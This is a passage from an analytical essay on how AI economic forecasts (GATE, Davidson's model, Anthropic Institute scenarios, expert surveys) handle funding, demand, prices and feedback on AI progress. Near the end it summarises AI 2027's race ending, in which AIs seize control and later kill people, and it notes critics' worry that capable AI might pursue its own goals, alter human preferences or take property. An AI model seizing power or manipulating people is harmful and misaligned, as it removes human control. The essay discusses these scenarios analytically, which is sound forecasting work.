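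The more natural reading is that the model is missing something that limits investment. It has no banks, bondholders or shareholders. The planner can move a quarter of world output into AI at once without persuading anyone to lend, and it can't default. Because one planner owns everything, the model can't produce the gap in borrowing costs that opened between CoreWeave and Alphabet in late 2026.

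Making a quantity endogenous doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Dean's simple projection for AI 2027 came much closer to actual spending in 2025 than GATE did. The comparison is a little unfair to GATE, since its planner's figure is the spending that would be best for households, not a prediction of what companies will do. But GATE's growth results depend on that figure, so if investors put in only a small fraction of it, AI takes longer to reach 30 percent of tasks and growth is slower in the meantime.

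GATE may also underestimate growth in some respects. In the model, AI does existing work but never speeds up discoveries outside AI, such as a better battery. The model also can't represent AI systems that rapidly improve their own software while the economy barely changes, as happens in AI 2027. Potlogea and Ho say that for software to improve that fast in GATE, the whole economy would have to grow at absurd rates, such as 1,000 percent a year. This seriously limits GATE as a test of AI 2027, because the disputed claim is that AI can take off before the economy does.

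### What economists made of GATE

Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, called it "an impressive achievement" and recommended publication. He particularly liked that it distinguishes software advances, which improve all chips, from hardware advances, which improve only new ones. He had not seen that distinction in an economic model before.

His main worry was that the model uses one fixed number for how well people and AI complement each other. An AI that does routine work today makes an experienced lawyer more valuable, but a better version might replace or supervise her. He thought that if this relationship changes as AI improves, many of the model's conclusions might change too. He also wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies, because small changes in the incentive to invest can have large effects on when work is automated.

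Golub found the trade-off between training and running AI unclear too. In GATE, a larger model needs less compute to do a hard task, yet companies usually charge more per word for larger models. Both could be true if the larger model does the task in far fewer words, but he wanted Epoch AI to explain this.

Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, in the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, were harsher about the numbers. Both put the chance of growth above 20 percent in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their estimates. Benzell reasoned that about a quarter of work can be done remotely, and that even AI that could do all of it would have to replace everyone in those jobs within two years, with no time to build robots for the rest. When he chose the most pessimistic settings GATE's website allows, growth still reached 10 percent in 2030. The model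 isn't much use for judging how likely such rapid growth is, because it can't produce a slow outcome.

Benzell's most important objection concerns saving. GATE has one typical household, so who receives the income makes no difference. But full automation would move all of workers' income to the owners of machines. Suppose workers save 10 percent of their income and owners save 70 percent. If workers receive 60 percent of income, the economy saves 34 percent of it, and if owners receive everything, it saves 70 percent. With other saving habits, saving could fall instead, as it does in Benzell's own work when young workers' wages pay for the economy's equipment. Since saving pays for investment, including this shift could speed up or slow down everything else in the model.

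Before Epoch AI finished the model, he had advised it to let users enter a saving rate directly. That would make part of the feedback exogenous again. It would also let readers see how much of the growth comes from an assumption about saving, which is now hidden in the planner's preferences.

Benzell and Fradkin also objected that the model gives every pair of tasks the same elasticity of substitution, so that hedge-trimming replaces bus-driving as easily as it replaces pouring coffee. Benzell advised users to choose a low elasticity, because a few tasks that nothing can replace will hold the economy back more than many that are easy to replace. His complaint that the starting level of 10 percent automation came from nowhere is less fair, because GATE's paper explains that this level was chosen to make the model's spending on compute match actual spending.

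Fradkin thought the model's main value was getting technologists and economists to argue about the same assumptions. That seems right, because the dispute about saving is much easier to settle than one about whether "the economy" will slow AI down.

### The model that came before GATE

GATE takes the FLOP gap from Tom Davidson, who published a compute-centric model of takeoff in 2023. In his model, as in GATE, AI automates a growing share of tasks as training compute increases, and the tasks it hasn't automated hold back output.

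The two models treat research and investment differently. In Davidson's, AI systems do a growing part of the research on chips and algorithms, so research speeds up as they improve. GATE counts only the money spent on research, whoever or whatever does the work. Davidson assumed growth rates for AI spending, with faster growth once AI had proved economically valuable, whereas GATE's planner calculates the spending. Davidson's approach doesn't explain why investors spend the money, but it avoids a sudden jump to $25 trillion. Forecasters can also model a funding crunch simply by lowering the growth rate for a few years.

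### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer model to estimate what different amounts of AI progress would do to the American economy by 2030. The model leaves out the economy's effects on AI, and the paper gives no probabilities for its scenarios. It was published in September 2026 by the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic, a company that sells AI and benefits if investors expect AI to transform the economy. The authors state that their views don't necessarily represent the company's. One of them, Chad Jones, also worked on the weak-links research that projects very slow growth from AI.

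The authors choose how far AI will have progressed by 2030, and the model calculates the consequences.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
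| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated one | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The third row is the product of the first two. It was about 1.4 percent in mid-2026, an estimate based partly on how people use Anthropic's Claude. From that level, the use of AI at work nearly triples even in the modest scenario and grows more than 20-fold in the extreme one.

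To estimate the gain in productivity, the model multiplies the share of work done with AI by the gain on that work and by labour's 60 percent share of income. For the substantial scenario, with the gain in logarithms, this is

0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032,

or about 3 percent. GDP rises by more than that, because AI also attracts investment in additional equipment.

### Job search and sticky wages

The model divides workers into two groups. About 62 percent have cognitive jobs, such as management, professional, sales and office work, and AI directly affects only them. Everyone else, from electricians to cooks, benefits from a richer economy without competing with AI. When AI takes over cognitive tasks, some workers have to change groups, which happens slowly.

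The model represents this by counting each person who looks for work outside their own group as only a fraction of a job seeker. In normal times the fraction is 0.17, which matches how often Americans change groups when they find a new job. In the extreme scenario it is 0.04, so 25 laid-off office workers looking for work as electricians or cooks have about the same chance of filling a vacancy as one experienced applicant. Employers in the growing occupations also take time to create jobs.

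Wages adjust slowly too. Each year, pay for cognitive work moves halfway to the level at which everyone attached to those jobs would be employed. If reaching that level would take a 20 percent pay cut, pay falls by only about 10 percent in the first year. Employers lay off some workers because they are still too expensive at that wage. If pay fell faster, unemployment would be lower, but office workers would be poorer.

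These are the results for the start of 2030:

| Result | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
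| Yearly return on capital | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Nearly all of the extra GDP goes to owners of capital, whose income rises by 81 percent. Within the workforce, earnings shift from office workers to construction and kitchen workers.

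The paper also reports a survey of 10,980 American adults about what they expect from AI. Entering the median answers into the model gave a result close to the substantial scenario. The answers varied widely, however, and about 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it.

### How much capital the scenarios need

In the model, owners supply 3 percent more capital for each 1 percent rise in what it earns before wear and tear. They charge more when capital is in short supply, so the average wage in the substantial scenario is about 2 percent higher than without AI. If investors supplied unlimited capital at the usual return, workers would eventually get the whole productivity gain, and the average wage would be 5.5 percent higher than without AI.

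The curve is the closest the model comes to representing funding, and the amounts are very large. Without AI, the model's capital stock would be about 3.5 times GDP, or roughly $120 trillion by 2030 at 2026 prices. Applied to that stock, the percentages in the table amount to about $3 trillion of extra capital in the modest scenario, $16 trillion in the substantial one and $67 trillion in the extreme one.

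According to forecasts that Vanguard collected, the largest cloud companies will spend just under $4 trillion from mid-2026 to the end of 2029. That could pay for the modest scenario or about a quarter of the substantial one, though many other companies would invest too. The extreme scenario needs capital, on top of ordinary investment, equal to about half of what the United States would produce over those three and a half years. Foreigners could supply some of it, which the paper allows for without specifying how much.

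Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at past rates would provide. They justify this by noting that companies can build data centres in a year or two and raise money for them around the world. That argument works for a few trillion dollars, but builders spending $67 trillion would run into the shortages of electricity, equipment and skilled workers that already make data centres expensive. If less capital were available, its owners would earn a higher return and wages would be lower. If capital were scarce enough, the average wage would be lower than without AI.

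### What happens to demand and to AI itself

The paper explicitly leaves out business cycles and possible disruption in financial markets. It also leaves out the effect of job losses on spending, so it can't produce the spiral in Citrini's memo. Unemployment is similar in both, at 11.9 percent in the paper's extreme scenario and 10.2 percent in the memo, but GDP grows 15 percent in the paper's scenario, while the memo has a recession.

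The omissions of finance and demand are connected. In the extreme scenario, output is a third higher than it would be without AI, but workers have no more to spend, so owners have to buy the extra output or invest it. Building $67 trillion of equipment would create plenty of demand, but much of that demand would disappear if lenders refused to pay for the equipment. The scenario therefore depends on investors both to fund the equipment and to keep demand high enough.

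The economy also doesn't affect how fast AI improves in the model. AI does speed up research, because a richer country spends more on it, but even in the extreme scenario this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. That research makes workers more productive but doesn't improve AI. The authors say any gains from AI improving itself are already "hard-coded" into the productivity figures they assume. Their results can't be evidence for or against a fast takeoff, since they chose the speed of AI progress at the start.

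They compare the extreme scenario with accounts such as *AI 2027*, but the scenario is much milder. Its AI does 30 percent of the economy's work in 2030 and has no effect on physical jobs. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, superintelligence has been building robots for two years by then. The extreme scenario is a better guide to what would happen if AI took over office work quickly but needed longer to take over other work.

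### What experts expect

Forecasters can also ask people for their overall judgement instead of writing equations. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, people with a record of very accurate forecasts, and the general public. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey with an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and the bank published the results as a working paper.

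The median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow 2.5 percent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. So these groups expect AI to help, but none expects anything like GATE's results.

Economists think this even though, on average, they gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. Asked to assume this scenario, economists forecast economic growth of 3.5 percent a year, and experts more broadly forecast about 4 percent. Economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, and experts attributed about half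 of that decline, around 10 million jobs, to AI.

AI is more capable in the survey's rapid scenario than in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, which has no robots, yet the economists expect less than a quarter as much growth. Adoption probably explains much of the difference. Respondents read that the survey's scenarios described what AI could do and that regulation or social norms might delay its use. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, people use AI for 60 percent of the work it can affect. If they used it for only 20 percent, as in the modest scenario, the same formula would give a productivity gain of about 5 percent instead of 14.

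Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. Models of the economy are therefore more useful than they would be if experts agreed on the consequences. Experts also disagreed more within each group than between groups, so differences between economists and AI companies don't fully explain the disagreement.

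An expert's forecast can include effects that no model covers. The economists surveyed cited slow adoption, an ageing population, policy responses and possible shortages of infrastructure as reasons for their forecasts. But a reader can't tell whether a respondent's forecast of 3.5 percent allows for a credit crunch, or what the respondent would forecast if one began. Each scenario in the survey also assumes a given level of AI progress, so the conditional forecasts, too, leave out the economy's effect on that progress.

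### Which feedbacks each forecast contains

The table shows whether each forecast determines four things internally: the money available for AI, total demand, prices, and AI progress. It includes the AI Futures Project's model for comparison, and Fornaro and Wolf's model, in which automation can cause a slump.

| Forecast | Funding | Demand | Prices | AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | No | No | No | Partly: AI speeds up research, but computing power follows a trend |
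| Davidson's takeoff model | Partly: spending grows at assumed rates, faster once AI proves useful | No | No | Yes |
| GATE | Yes, but a planner decides and nobody lends | No | Partly: fast expansion costs more, but there are no wages or interest rates | Yes |
| Anthropic Institute | Partly: higher returns attract capital, with no effect on AI | No | Partly: wages and the return on capital, but no separate price for compute | No |
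| Expert survey | Left to respondents | Left to respondents | Left to respondents | No, in the forecasts for each scenario |
| Fornaro and Wolf | Partly: companies choose how much to invest, with no effect on AI | Yes | Yes: wages and prices | No |

None of these models closes all four loops. GATE comes closest to capturing how money leads to AI progress, but it assumes that everything the economy produces is bought. Fornaro and Wolf's model includes the demand shortfalls that GATE leaves out, but its technology comes from outside the model and doesn't respond to a slump.

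Joining the two would be difficult. To get wages and interest rates out of GATE, Epoch AI would have to decide how many companies compete and how much each can charge, and it chose a planner to avoid those decisions. It would still like to have these prices, partly because it could check them against real markets long before full automation. If GATE let AI speed up research in general, growth would accelerate without limit under many settings, and the planner could no longer compare one infinitely rich future with another.

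Benzell wanted a model with different kinds of household, a government budget and regulations that could speed AI up or slow it down. He was particularly concerned about public debt, because a takeoff could raise interest rates while the government spent more on laid-off workers or an arms race. He said on the podcast that he had a research plan for such a model but no funding for it.

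## When leaving out feedback makes a forecast less credible

No forecaster can model the whole world, so leaving out some feedback is a weak objection to a forecast unless that feedback would have changed one of its claims. Modellers have argued about such omissions since at least the early 1970s, when a book based on a computer simulation of the world's future became a bestseller.

### A model of the world without prices

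*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report by Donella Meadows and colleagues, used the World3 model to simulate population, industry, farming, pollution and natural resources up to 2100. In its standard run, growth continues into the twenty-first century until extracting the remaining resources takes up too much of industry's equipment. Output and population then fall steeply. The book sold 10 million copies, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*, and critics at the University of Sussex published a rebuttal longer than the book.

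World3 had many feedback loops. It grew out of a model by Jay Forrester, a professor of management at MIT, who thought people were bad at working out the effects of feedback in their heads. *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971) gives the example of cheap housing in a declining city. The housing takes up land that employers could have used and attracts more people looking for work, so it can leave the city poorer.

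The economist William Nordhaus criticised Forrester's model in 1973 for lacking a price mechanism. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises. Buyers then use less, miners look for more, and engineers develop substitutes. Suppose the world has 100 years' supply of a metal at the present rate of use. If use grows 4 percent a year, the metal runs out in 41 years. But if use grows at that rate for only 20 years, and rising prices then make it fall 4 percent a year, the metal never runs out.

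Nordhaus (1973) also studied energy, which he expected to run short first if the world was heading for such a crisis. Nordhaus (1992) later wrote that the critics had convinced many people that markets and new technology could keep scarce resources from seriously slowing growth. The modellers never accepted this argument. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had compared the model's birth rates with income alone, although in the model they also depend on food, crowding and pollution. A later essay on the website Resilience criticised economists for expecting gradual change when real systems sometimes crash.

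Later comparisons with data did not settle the dispute. Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, found in 2008 that 30 years of data fitted the standard run well. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found a closer fit with two other runs, one that ends in collapse and one in which new technology prevents the worst of it. The runs diverge mainly after the period she could check. Events up to late 2026 are a similarly limited test of *AI 2027*, because its most disputed claims are about later years.

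Like World3, *AI 2027* models one kind of feedback carefully (in its case, better AI speeding up AI research) but mostly leaves out prices. The comparison is less useful for judging how much that omission matters, because the timescales differ. World3 covers more than a century, long enough for high prices to bring new mines into use. In a nine-month takeoff, high electricity prices would slow AI companies down well before anyone could finish a new power station.

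### Trends that change when governments act on them

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised forecasters for assuming that past relationships would survive a change of policy. For example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, partly because prices rose before wages did, which made it profitable to hire. But if a government aims for 5 percent inflation every year, workers will ask for raises that are 5 percentage points higher, and the extra hiring will stop.

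The same criticism applies to the trend in AI companies' chip purchases. Suppose a government announces that every AI chip bought from next January will need a $10,000 permit. Companies will buy as many as they can in December, and far fewer in the new year. Someone who subtracts the permit's effect from the old trend will miss the December rush, which could leave companies with more chips when the policy starts than they would have had without it.

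The Lucas critique applies less to the technical side of AI. How well a system performs after a given amount of training doesn't depend on what investors expect. A forecaster can therefore extend a trend in performance per unit of effective compute with more confidence than a trend in how much compute companies buy.

### Climate scenarios without climate damage

Climate researchers deliberately leave an important feedback out of their Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which combine five stories about the world with projections of population and income up to 2100. The income projections exclude the damage that climate change would do, so people end up richest in the pathway that relies most on fossil fuels. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) cites the pathways as a lesson for people who write AI scenarios.

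This lets other researchers add their own estimates of the damage without counting it twice. How they model the damage matters a great deal over such a long period. An economy that grows 2 percent a year for 80 years becomes 4.9 times as large. If climate damage destroys a tenth of its output at the end, it is 4.4 times as large. If the damage instead reduces growth to 1.5 percent a year, it is only 3.3 times as large.

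Similarly, *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties into five possible futures. The scenarios leave out any response by the British government so that officials can add a policy and consider what it would change.

Leaving out a feedback is reasonable if readers know it is missing and someone else adds it later. Many research teams estimate climate damage, but few people have tried to add lenders, wages and prices to a detailed AI scenario. Climate damage also builds up over decades, so a climate scenario that ignores it may still be nearly right about the next ten years. Investors can react to news about AI the same day, so an AI scenario that ignores them may become inaccurate sooner.

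### Reasons to model the economy

*AI 2027* and its compute forecast give different figures for OpenBrain's 2026 revenue. A model that included the economy could not do this, because its figures would have to be consistent.

Equations also make assumptions easier to find and dispute. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 estimates of how much AI will add to growth. One of the lowest comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who assumes that AI can affect 20 percent of tasks, that using it will be profitable for 23 percent of those within ten years, and that it will cut their labour costs by 27 percent. If labour makes up about 57 percent of total costs, the gain in productivity is

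0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same kind of formula with different estimates and got a gain almost ten times as large. A reader who wants to know which is right can compare their numbers one at a time, which is much harder to do with two stories.

People can also check some of a model's predictions long before the main event. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects computers to transform human life, argued in 2001 that accelerating technology would let the American economy grow faster than 3.5 percent a year. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) found that growth exceeded this rate in only two years between 2002 and 2024, one at the start of the housing bubble and the other after the pandemic recession.

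Kurzweil later argued that GDP leaves out most of the value of free digital services. That may be true, but governments can't tax value that nobody pays for, so such progress wouldn't help them pay off their debts. FAI also used a simple statistical model to consider what growth would be evidence of an AI boom. It found that annualised growth of 5 percent in one quarter of 2027 would be within the normal range, while 10 percent would be far outside it.

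### Reasons to leave it out

Cunningham collected estimates ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. Economists disagree so much that adding one of their models to an AI scenario could easily make the scenario worse. The highest estimate comes from Epoch AI's GATE model, whose lead author said he did not expect growth that fast over the next ten years. Readers may take a precise figure more seriously than the people who calculated it do.

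It can also be unclear whether a feedback speeds AI up or slows it down. Suppose a recession cuts sales at an AI company's customers by 10 percent, but leads them to spend 15 percent more on AI per dollar of sales. The AI company's revenue then rises by 3.5 percent. A forecaster who included only the drop in customers' sales would predict a 10 percent fall in revenue, a larger error than ignoring the recession and predicting no change.

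The AI Futures Project made a mistake of this kind with a feedback it did include. Its original timelines model assumed that if AI made software research twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast. Eli Lifland told AXRP that this ignored how discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. If algorithms were close to their theoretical limits, even AI that made researchers a million times as productive would achieve little. Correcting this mistake was one reason the group's newer model gave later dates.

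The feedback may not have time to matter in a short forecast. Lifland said compute growth slows slightly in *AI 2027*, but that this makes little difference over two years.

### Do economists leave out more than they add?

Some AI safety writers and a few economists who agree with them argue that economic models leave out the most important effects of advanced AI. Economists usually treat AI as capital, like a tractor. But an AI system that could start companies, learn new jobs and copy itself would have much in common with a worker, and it might own property or have its own goals. Most economic models also assume that people's preferences are stable and that the law protects their property. A much more capable AI might be able to change those preferences or take that property, so these critics think standard economics can mislead people about a world with such systems.

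Forecasters have a good reply to the argument that people will always find work because AI has better things to do. That argument assumes AI's time is limited. If a company can start another copy whenever it needs one, using AI for care work doesn't take it away from coding. Suppose a copy costs $1 an hour to run and does as much care work as ten people. Nobody who only wants the work done would pay a human carer more than 10 cents an hour. People would still have a comparative advantage in care, but they couldn't live on that wage. The argument for human work is stronger if scarce chips make the copies expensive.

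One critic calculates that a model that depends on ten such assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, holds in only 0.6 percent of possible futures. This is too harsh, because it treats the assumptions as independent and supposes that any single error would reverse the result. Allowing AI systems to buy things for themselves, for example, wouldn't obviously change a prediction that workers' share of income will fall.

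The criticism is strongest for the period after AI systems become more capable than people. It is a poor reason to leave out lenders and customers before then, when the people deciding whether to finance a data centre still have ordinary preferences and legal rights. Standard economics should work best in the years before a takeoff, and what happens in those years determines how many chips AI companies have when it starts.

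### How to tell whether an omission matters

The size of a feedback depends on how much it changes the growth of an input, and for how long. Suppose chips suddenly cost 20 percent more, leaving an AI company with a sixth less compute than planned. If its effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it makes up the loss in less than a month. A fall in the growth rate does more damage because the loss increases every year.

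How much an omitted feedback matters depends partly on how quickly it acts relative to the length of the forecast. Lost wages, for example, would hardly affect a nine-month takeoff but could affect one that lasts five years. The years before the takeoff count too, since a funding crisis then would have time to reduce the supply of chips.

A forecaster should also work out whether the missing feedback would speed up or slow down the outcome, which isn't always obvious. Lifland told AXRP that the original takeoff model assumed no new chips after the superhuman coder. Adding chip purchases would therefore have made the takeoff faster, and a funding crisis could slow it only by taking away chips the company already had. If nobody knows the direction of the effect, the forecaster should widen the range of dates instead of moving them all later.

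Suppose an AI milestone requires 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's best system used. Compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. The wait in years is

log(1,000) / log(15) ≈ 2.6.

If a shortage of money reduces compute growth to 1.5-fold a year, effective compute grows only 4.5-fold a year and the wait is 4.6 years. This assumes that algorithms improve as fast as before. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so algorithmic progress may slow too.

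| What happens | Compute growth per year | Algorithm growth per year | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 5-fold | 3-fold | 2.6 |
| Compute slows at once | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.6 |
| Compute slows and algorithms slow somewhat | 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 6.3 |
| Algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold | 10.1 |
| Compute slows after two years | 5-fold, then 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 3.0 |
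| Compute slows for two years, then recovers | 1.5-fold, then 5-fold | 3-fold | 3.4 |

A forecaster who expects the milestone soon can therefore reasonably worry less about funding. If the slowdown comes after two years, it delays the milestone by only five months. The effect of compute on algorithms deserves more attention, since it accounts for the difference between a wait of 4.6 years and one of 10 years.

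Faster research could also cancel the slowdown. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year but AI helped algorithms improve 10-fold instead of 3-fold, effective compute would still grow 15-fold. A forecaster who models the shortage of money but not AI's contribution to research would overestimate the delay.

Uncertainty about what the milestone requires can matter as much as funding. On the original trend, the requirement would have to be about 250 times higher to cause the same two-year delay as the slowdown in compute. An error that large is possible because nobody has built such a system yet. Lifland said people disagree wildly about how capable AI has to be to replace human programmers.

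### Dates, order, ending and advice

Leaving out feedback is most likely to undermine a scenario's dates, especially the later ones. In his interview with AXRP, Lifland gave roughly a 20 percent chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027, with a median of about 2032 and a 25 percent chance that it would arrive after the late 2030s. He said his later dates extended so far partly because compute and research staff can't keep growing at the current rate. The chance of an early arrival depends much less on that slowdown.

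Economic feedback is less likely to change the order of technical steps. An AI company is likely to automate programming before the whole of AI research whether or not credit is cheap. But a delay can change which political and economic events happen before each step. If the automated coder arrives in 2031, voters may already have lived through years of layoffs, and China may have had time to build its own supply of advanced chips. The same AI system would then arrive under different laws and a different balance of power.

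Whether humans end up in control depends mainly on the AI systems' goals and whether anyone can stop them. A recession in 2026 would be weak evidence about either, though it could give safety researchers more time. The economy has more influence on when the ending comes. In the race ending, AIs have effectively won by the end of 2027, but they wait until 2030 to kill people so they can first build factories and power plants that run without humans. If building these took ten years, people would live longer but still lose control. Leaving out economic feedback does much more to weaken claims about how rich everyone becomes, such as the 200-fold growth in *AI 2040*, because these are claims about the economy itself.

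Lucas argued that policy advice has to still work after people react to it. A chip permit may cause stockpiling, and a dividend that depends on very fast growth may be unaffordable if growth is merely fast. Stronger security at AI companies would be useful in either case. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends evaluating strategies across several plausible futures, because neither expertise nor forecasting methods predict AI reliably. One of these futures should include a funding crisis.

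### Why a detailed story persuades

Adding a detail to a story can make it easier to believe, even though it can't make the story more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was 0.47 percent and the first group's was 0.14 percent, although every future that fits the second description also fits the first. The invasion supplied a reason for suspending relations, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

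The AI Futures Project acknowledges in its essay on testing policies with scenarios that writers can overestimate the chance of a future they have described in detail, and can become more confident while still being confused about the parts they skipped. Lifland thought there was perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance that AI systems would develop the specific goals they have in *AI 2027*, and the scenario contains many other equally uncertain details.

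Adding detail to a story usually makes it less probable, but economic details can be an exception because the story may already depend on them. *AI 2027* doesn't discuss who lends the money, but someone has to pay for its chips, so the story already assumes that funding continues. Saying so wouldn't make it less likely. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of an automated coder by some date if funding continues, a 10 percent chance if it collapses, and a 20 percent chance of a collapse. The overall chance is 26 percent. A forecaster who forgot about funding and said 30 percent would be four percentage points too high, and readers couldn't correct the figure without knowing what it assumed.

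### The case for concrete scenarios

The AI Futures Project compares scenarios to war plans. A general who proposes an invasion has to say which troops land where and how the enemy might respond, and the group thinks people with plans for AI should be equally specific. For example, someone who recommends retraining workers replaced by AI would have to say which jobs the workers would move to and how long AI would take to learn those jobs too.

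Writing a scenario has also exposed problems in the group's own ideas. When the group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause, it realised that the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet, so it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology. Lifland said the group also spent some time trying to write a good ending for *AI 2027* in which a slowdown of two or three months wasn't enough to make AI safe, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic. The group learned from this that its good ending relied on luck, although failing to find a realistic alternative doesn't prove that none exists.

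AI 2027 has two endings, partly so that readers would not think its writers were certain of either. The writers were less successful at conveying their uncertainty about the date. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's essay accused Daniel Kokotajlo of telling everyone there were only a year or two left. Kokotajlo replied that the team had always given a range of dates and that his own median had been 2028. But the scenario's title contains a single year, and many more people will remember the title than the range.

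The group suggests that scenario writers ask whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already done what best serves their interests, given what others are doing. Readers objected that political leaders often act on ego or whim. Kokotajlo answered that a plan can depend on someone acting against their own interests, as long as its author explains why they would. Asking the same about banks, bondholders and customers could bring more economics into the group's scenarios. If lenders in a scenario keep financing data centres at ordinary interest rates while AI threatens to make most of their other borrowers' businesses worthless, the writer should explain why.
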